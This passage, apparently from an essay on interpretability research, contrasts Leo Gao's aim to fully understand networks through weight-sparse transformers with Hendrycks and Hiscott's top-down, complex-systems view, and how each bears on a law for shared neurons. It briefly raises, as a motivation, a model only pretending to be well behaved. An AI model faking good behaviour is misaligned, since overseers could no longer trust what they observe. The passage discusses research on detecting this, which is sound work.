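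Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious approach in the same month. He wants to fully understand how networks work, and argues that this would help most with questions that behaviour alone can't settle, such as whether a model is only pretending to be well behaved. His team pursues this goal with weight-sparse transformers, an attempt to train networks that people can read. A derivation of shared neurons would fit Gao's goal better than Nanda's, but Gao's method doesn't depend on one.

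Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had argued earlier in 2025 that the ambitious goal is misguided. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with representations spread over many neurons. Their argument counts against explaining a model neuron by neuron, but not against predicting averages, since meteorologists can predict air pressure without following single molecules. Their reasoning also implies that researchers could have an excellent law for the number of shared neurons and still be wrong to look for a model's goals in single neurons.
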